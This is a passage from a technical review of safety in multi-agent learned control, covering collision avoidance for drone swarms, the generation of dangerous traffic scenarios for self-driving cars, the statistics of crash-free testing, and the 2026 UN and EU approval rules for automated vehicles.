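In tests with 1,024 agents and 128 obstacles, more than 98 per cent of agents reached their goals safely, which leaves up to 20 that crashed or never arrived. This figure isn't comparable with the Berkeley results, which count an episode as a failure if any agent collides. The simulated agents also keep flying unaffected after a collision, so the cascades that Batra and colleagues saw can't occur. In complex settings with more realistic motion, including a model of the Crazyflie, the success rate was only somewhat above 55 per cent.

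Deadlock becomes more common as the space fills up. The policy stays close to a simple goal-seeking controller, which cannot get around a blockage. The method's predecessor, *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023), had the same weakness, partly because it switched abruptly between seeking the goal and avoiding collisions.

In *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation via Constrained HJB-Informed Learning*, Wang, Shu and colleagues (2025) replace the simple controller with a learned estimate of the long-term cost of reaching the goal. In three small simulated scenes, GCBF+ agents got stuck twice and hit an obstacle once, while all the agents using the new method reached their goals. The new method also did better with 256 and 1,024 agents, and the gap widened as the researchers added obstacles. The safety proof again assumes a valid barrier,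 which the trained network only approximates.

Another option is to keep a safety calculation on board but choose one that takes little computation. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned policy to choose a nearby waypoint for each agent and a fixed formula to adjust the motion towards it. The formula keeps a distance that includes braking room, and each agent applies it separately to its nearest neighbours. In six simulated tasks, between 98.6 and 99.9 per cent of agents stayed safe. In one drone task, the formula alone kept almost every agent safe, but only 43 per cent succeeded, compared with 94 per cent when the learned policy chose the waypoints.

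Guo and colleagues trace the remaining violations to the gaps between time steps, neighbours left out of the formula, and things the agents couldn't sense, none of which their proof covers. A fixed formula is easier to inspect than a learned barrier, but it depends just as much on correct information.

### What outdoor flight adds

Outdoors, wind can push a velocity-controlled drone towards a wall, on top of the velocity that its policy commands. In the Berkeley bound, this push adds to the policy's own error, and their sum must stay below 0.225 m/s. A push of 0.3 m/s would therefore void the guarantee even if the policy copied the filter perfectly. A steady wind that moves all the drones alike doesn't change the distances between them, so for collisions between drones, a gust that hits only one of them is more dangerous.

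Drones also push air down onto one another. Batra's simulator did not include this downwash, yet the real drones recovered from it. This is encouraging, but a Crazyflie can bounce off another one and keep flying, while a heavy delivery drone that lost control for a second could injure someone on the street below.

Delay uses up the buffer, as it does for connected cars. In the Berkeley study's simulations, two velocity-controlled agents approaching each other at the top speed of 2 m/s each lose their whole 20 cm buffer in one control period.

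The best argument for removing the filter is that a policy that relies on its own sensors can keep working when the radio fails. The flights have not yet tested this, because the laptop supplied each drone's observations. With cameras on board, the main worry would be late detection instead of late messages. Two drones closing at 2 m/s each, and able to brake at 6 m/s², need about a metre between their centres to stop in time. With a sensing range of three metres, they have half a second to detect each other before they must brake. A low sun or a cluttered background could easily delay detection by that long.

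Most of these methods assume that every drone helps avoid collisions, and a failed drone breaks that assumption. In the Berkeley proof for local sensing, each agent is responsible for half of the permitted closing speed, and two agents can't collide if neither exceeds its half by 0.3 m/s. A drone with a dead motor will not stay within its half. To the other drones it is a moving obstacle, and the obstacles in the Berkeley study were stationary. Wang's team flew eight Crazyflies without a collision past a large moving obstacle that was not included in training, but this was one experiment, and the obstacle was not a teammate that stopped cooperating halfway through a manoeuvre.

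A policy trained to copy the filter also copies its assumptions. If a heavy parcel lengthens a drone's stopping distance, an engineer could change the braking limit in an on-board filter before take-off. A copied policy would brake too late until someone retrained it, unless its training had included different loads.

A drone could at least detect some of these problems in flight. It can calculate from its own observations, without solving the joint problem, how far its chosen action exceeds its share of the permitted closing speed. Gadipudi and colleagues plan to use this number to decide which situations need more training. A drone could also use it to trigger an emergency manoeuvre.

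## Training and testing on rare dangerous situations

Recordings of ordinary driving, like the Berkeley drones' flights, contain few dangerous moments to learn from. Engineers can replay these moments more often during training or generate new ones. They still have to show that the finished cars are safe in ordinary traffic, which takes far more driving than most studies contain because danger is rare there.

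### Measuring a near miss

A safety-critical scenario is one in which a wrong or late action is likely to cause serious harm. In a multi-agent scenario, the danger comes from how several road users move in relation to one another. For example, a car might be unable to stop in time behind a braking lorry, or to change lanes without hitting the motorcycle beside it.

Researchers usually measure the danger of a situation with two measures of time. Time to collision is the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which it is closing, so a car 20 m behind another and 10 m/s faster has a time to collision of 2 seconds. Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it, such as the 0.8 seconds between a pedestrian stepping out of a car's path and the car passing that spot.

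Both measures miss some dangers. Two cars travelling 3 m apart at 30 m/s have an infinite time to collision, because the gap isn't closing, yet even slight braking by the front car could cause a crash. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, the European Commission has reported a test of such measures on driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, time to collision rated the crash as more dangerous about 83 per cent of the time (a score of 0.832), and the distance to the vehicle ahead did so about 88 per cent of the time (0.883). Neither measure would show that the motorcycle has blocked the car's escape from the lorry, since each compares only two road users at a time.

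### A second model for dangerous moments

In their April 2025 method, Wang, Chen and colleagues use these measures to decide how strongly to correct a policy. A task model proposes an action $a_{\text{task}}$. A safety model, with only 27 per cent as many parameters, takes in the situation and the proposal and suggests an action $a_{\text{safe}}$ of its own. The car carries out a blend:

$$a = a_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,(a_{\text{safe}} - a_{\text{task}}).$$

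The weight $\alpha$ is $\alpha_0$, a constant between 0.5 and 1, when the measured risk reaches a threshold, and $1 - \alpha_0$ otherwise. Suppose $\alpha_0$ is 0.8, the task model outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s², and the safety model outputs braking at 6 m/s². The car brakes at 4.4 m/s² if the risk is high and accelerates at 0.4 m/s² if it is low.

This is weaker than a safety filter, because the task model always has some influence and nothing checks the result. A blend can be worse than either proposal. If the task model steers 10 degrees left around an obstacle and the safety model steers 10 degrees right, the car steers 6 degrees right, which may not be enough to avoid the obstacle. The paper also applies the formula to the probabilities of actions instead of the actions themselves, in which case the car would follow the task model one time in five at the most dangerous moments.

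The second part of the method decides which experiences to replay in training. Each recorded moment gets a risk score, which rises as the two times get shorter and when a hazardous event occurs, such as a car cutting in. The chance of drawing moment $i$ is its share of the total risk:

$$p_i = \frac{\text{risk}_i}{\sum_j \text{risk}_j}.$$

A minimum score keeps routine driving in the training samples. In the earlier example, where one moment in 10,000 was dangerous, only about one update in 40 included such a moment. If dangerous moments score 1 and the rest score a minimum of 0.1, more than one update in five includes one. The algorithm also weights each drawn sample, normally to cancel the oversampling. If the weights cancel it completely, dangerous moments have the same total influence as before, but that influence is spread more evenly across training, with a smaller effect each time.

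### What the 92 per cent leaves out

Wang, Chen and colleagues tested the method on four scenarios, which they chose from a benchmark with 44 types of interaction and rebuilt with more automated vehicles. They compared it with three standard algorithms that use central control: two versions of deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, and PPO. The table shows the percentage of runs with a collision.

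| Scenario | Q-learning | Improved Q-learning | PPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes hard | 48.0 | 33.0 | 31.5 | 0.0 |
| Pedestrian steps out from a blind spot | 21.0 | 32.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Parked car pulls out | 19.5 | 33.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Group of pedestrians crosses at a junction | 97.5 | 93.5 | 97.5 | 4.0 |

The paper reports a reduction in collisions of up to 92.17 per cent. This appears to be a difference in percentage points, since it matches the last row, where the baselines average 96.17 per cent and the new method has 4.00 per cent. The relative reduction would be 95.8 per cent.

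The new method still had a collision in one run out of 25, which neither number shows. A relative reduction would be just as large if collisions had fallen from 0.96 per cent to 0.04 per cent. The relative reduction also depends on the baseline, and algorithms that crash almost every time are easy to beat. None of the three baseline algorithms was designed for safety, so a comparison with MACPO or a braking-based filter would have been much more informative.

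The reward used to train the safety model also favoured a specific manoeuvre in each scenario. It favoured steering around the hazard in the first three and braking in the fourth, and the cars learned those manoeuvres. A car on a real street gets no such signal about which kind of scenario it is in.

To turn such results into a crash rate, an engineer needs to know how often each scenario occurs:

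$$\text{collisions per km} = \sum_k f_k\,p_k,$$

where $f_k$ is how often scenario $k$ occurs per kilometre and $p_k$ is the chance of a collision when it does. If a car met a group of jaywalkers once every 10,000 km and had a collision 4 per cent of the time, this scenario alone would cause a collision every 250,000 km. American drivers have a police-reported crash only about every 800,000 km, so a 92 per cent improvement can still leave a car much more dangerous than a person.

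### Generating dangerous traffic

Four hand-picked scenarios can't cover everything that can go wrong on the road, so other researchers use programs to generate new ones. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) divides these programs into two groups. Some search for conditions that make the tested car fail, and others steer a generative model of traffic towards dangerous outcomes. Both kinds must produce scenarios that are plausible as well as dangerous, because the easiest way to cause a crash is to have another car drive straight at the tested car, which teaches engineers very little.

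*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) turns a harmless simulated scene into a dangerous one in two steps. First, a large language model supplied with traffic regulations and accident records generates simulator code for one road user whose behaviour threatens the tested car. The program then identifies the most important background vehicles and changes their paths so that they leave the tested car less room and block its view. Tested on several driving policies trained by reinforcement learning, the method found on average 32 per cent more severe collision cases than earlier methods. This figure is also relative, and the additional crashes make the method better only if they could happen in real traffic.

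*SaFeR* (2026) deals with plausibility more directly. A model of human driving first assigns a probability to each possible next move of a simulated driver. The program then picks dangerous moves from among the likely ones. If a driver has a 14 per cent chance of drifting left and a 0.1 per cent chance of turning across the road, the program might choose the drift but would exclude the turn. This keeps the traffic believable but leaves out the strangest behaviour, which also causes some real crashes.

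Simulated drivers can also crash by accident. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the two best entries to a 2024 competition for realistic simulated traffic, vehicles collided in 5 to 6 per cent of scenarios, although the recorded drivers they imitated hardly ever did. If a tested car makes a fatal mistake in one of 1,000 scenarios and a simulated driver hits it by accident in 50 others, engineers have to examine 51 crashes to find the one the car caused. The paper's own agents, trained by self-play, collided in only 0.44 per cent of 10,000 unfamiliar scenarios. But simulated drivers that almost never make mistakes poorly represent the drivers who cause accidents, unless engineers deliberately make them err.

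### Crashes that nobody could avoid

A car travelling at 50 km/h needs 12 m to stop if it brakes instantly at 8 m/s², so it can't stop in time for a pedestrian who steps out 8 m ahead. If training gives the same penalty for every collision, braking and not braking score equally, and the car learns nothing useful from this case. With enough such cases, it may learn that the only safe policy is not to drive, as Lerer and Peysakhovich's agents did when the penalties for crashes were too large too early.

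Braking would still have cut the impact speed to about 29 km/h, which could save the pedestrian's life. A penalty that grows with impact speed would train the car to brake. Whether a crash is avoidable also often depends on when the scenario starts. If this one started three seconds earlier, the car could learn to slow down beside parked vehicles.

One way to avoid wasting time on hopeless cases is to choose scenarios by how much the policy can learn from them. Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, tested several scores for this in self-play. One of them is

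$$U = p\,(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the share of cars in the scenario that reach their goals. The score is highest when half of them succeed, and zero when all or none do. Choosing scenarios by scores of this general kind, instead of at random, produced a 99 per cent success rate a billion training steps earlier and cut training time by 77 per cent.

For safety, though, this score has two weaknesses. If one car in ten fails whatever it does and the others always succeed, $p$ stays at 0.9 and the score at 0.09, so training keeps returning to a scenario from which the cars can learn nothing more. And a scenario that goes wrong for one car in 1,000 scores only 0.001, even though safety engineers want to find such rare failures. Koprulu and colleagues also propose a stricter version of the score with a safety-critical definition of success. This changes what counts as a failure, but rare failures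 still get little weight.

With several cars, it is also harder to decide which crashes count as "unavoidable". A generator that controls every surrounding vehicle can box the tested car in and force a crash. Training against such coordinated traffic is likely to produce a car that never merges. The cars in Tartu had the opposite problem, since they trained among drivers who nearly always braked for them. The right mixture of aggressive and yielding drivers depends on how real drivers behave, which a generator that searches only for crashes can't determine.

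### What a clean record can show

Suppose a car completes $N$ independent trials without a crash. If its true chance of crashing is $p$ per trial, the probability of such a record is $(1-p)^N$. The largest $p$ that would still produce a clean record at least 5 per cent of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

When a number of test runs produce no crash, the 95 per cent upper bound on the crash rate is about three divided by that number. The Berkeley study simulated 1,800 episodes without a collision, which is compatible with a crash rate of up to about one in 600. Only 1,200 of those episodes involved more than one agent, so the bound for coordination is about one in 400. The collision rates that Wang, Chen and colleagues report are all multiples of 0.5 per cent, which would fit 200 runs per scenario. If they did use 200 runs, their result of no collisions with the braking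 car allows a true rate of up to 1.5 per cent.

The same rule applies to distance. To show that a car has fewer than one crash per 800,000 km, engineers need 2.4 million km without a crash. If one crash occurs, the requirement rises to about 3.8 million km. For injuries a hundred times rarer than ordinary crashes, they would need 240 million km without an injury.

This test is also hard for safe cars to pass. A fleet that crashes on average once per 800,000 km has a 5 per cent chance of driving 2.4 million km without a crash, as intended. But a fleet twice as safe has only a 22 per cent chance, and one ten times as safe still fails about a quarter of the time. A company whose cars are moderately safer therefore has to drive them much further than the minimum distance to prove it.

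### A thousand copies are not a thousand trials

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. Cars that share a policy easily break the first assumption. If 1,000 of them each drive 2,400 km in the same dry week, the combined 2.4 million km provide no evidence about how they will drive on the first icy morning, when a flaw in the policy could affect all of them.

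Statisticians have a rough correction for trials that come in groups:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of trials in each group and $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. If 1,800 episodes came from 18 road layouts with 100 episodes each, and $\rho$ were 0.1, they would be worth about 165 independent episodes. The bound would then be one in 55 instead of one in 600.

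Interaction makes the problem worse because copies of the same policy always share a convention. More meetings between them, such as those in Gigaflow's 3 million km between incidents, never test that convention against a different one. To learn how often training produces a dangerous convention, engineers have to count training runs. Even if ten runs produced no dangerous convention, the true rate could still be as high as 26 per cent.

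An update restarts the count of kilometres driven, because the earlier driving tested a different policy. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 100 km a day needs 24 days to cover 2.4 million km, so a company that retrains its policy every two weeks would never reach that distance with one policy. Some of the old evidence may still apply if the change is small, such as a corrected speed limit on a map. This is much harder to argue for a retrained network, because training that fixes its behaviour at one junction can alter its behaviour at another.

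In shared traffic, one company's update also weakens the evidence that other companies' cars are safe. If an update makes company A's cars more assertive, company B's cars face situations that B's testing never included, although B has changed nothing and may not know about A's update.

### What approval rules require

Regulators mostly ask manufacturers to argue that their vehicles are safe, rather than to drive a set number of kilometres. In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the main requirements: audited safety management, credible test environments, monitoring after deployment, and driving at least as good as a competent human's.

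The central document is the safety case, a structured set of claims and evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The draft rules set no quantitative performance requirements, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley. A Japanese official who helped lead the drafting said the rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring (session reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). This is sensible because a crash rate is hard to prove before deployment, but it means that much depends on which hazards the manufacturer thinks to include in the safety case.

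One of the two UN texts, the regulation for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, is still a draft. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of those countries object within six months of a notification that the United Nations (2026) issued in late July. China has its own mandatory standard, which will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

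The rules also have to deal with unavoidable crashes. The draft that Sidley quotes requires that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". An older UN regulation on automated lane keeping, available through Lexploria, covers only collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". A later proposal, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would stop using "collision" as an example of a failure to meet the new requirements, because other road users cause some collisions and others are unavoidable.

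The European Union's 2022 rules, published on EUR-Lex, require a car to handle "all reasonably foreseeable critical traffic scenarios" in the conditions it was designed for. Manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria, based partly on accident data and the performance of careful human drivers. The car must also record which software version was running whenever a safety-relevant event occurs, so investigators can at least count these events separately for each version. A clash between two companies' conventions is arguably foreseeable, since researchers have produced such clashes in simulation, but an approval authority might not agree.

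The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which covers cars that park themselves, contains the clearest mention of automated cars meeting each other. Its definition of a moving object explicitly includes another fully automated vehicle. In one of its tests, a second vehicle reaches a junction at about the same time as the car, which must respect the right of way. This closely resembles the junction with two training runs, but the second vehicle can have a human driver, so a car could pass the test without ever meeting another company's software. The regulation also limits self-parking cars to 30 km/h, where mistakes do less harm.

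Regulators have begun to consider failures of whole fleets. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for such failures to the UN rules, and Britain suggested considering requirements for cars whose expected remote support doesn't arrive. Both proposals, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, address problems that San Francisco had in the blackout. Japan was concerned that if a single AI model does everything in a car from perception to decisions, investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure or find its cause.

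Testing different companies' cars against each other would need more than a new clause, because a manufacturer can't run its car against a policy that a competitor keeps secret. In September 2026, the UN working party on automated vehicles set up a task force on exchanging scenario-relevant information, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Shared scenarios would help companies learn from each other's near misses. However, a recording of a competitor's car can't react to the car under test, so testers can't use it to learn which car would give way. To find out, companies would have to let an independent laboratory run their policies together and repeat the test whenever a policy changed.
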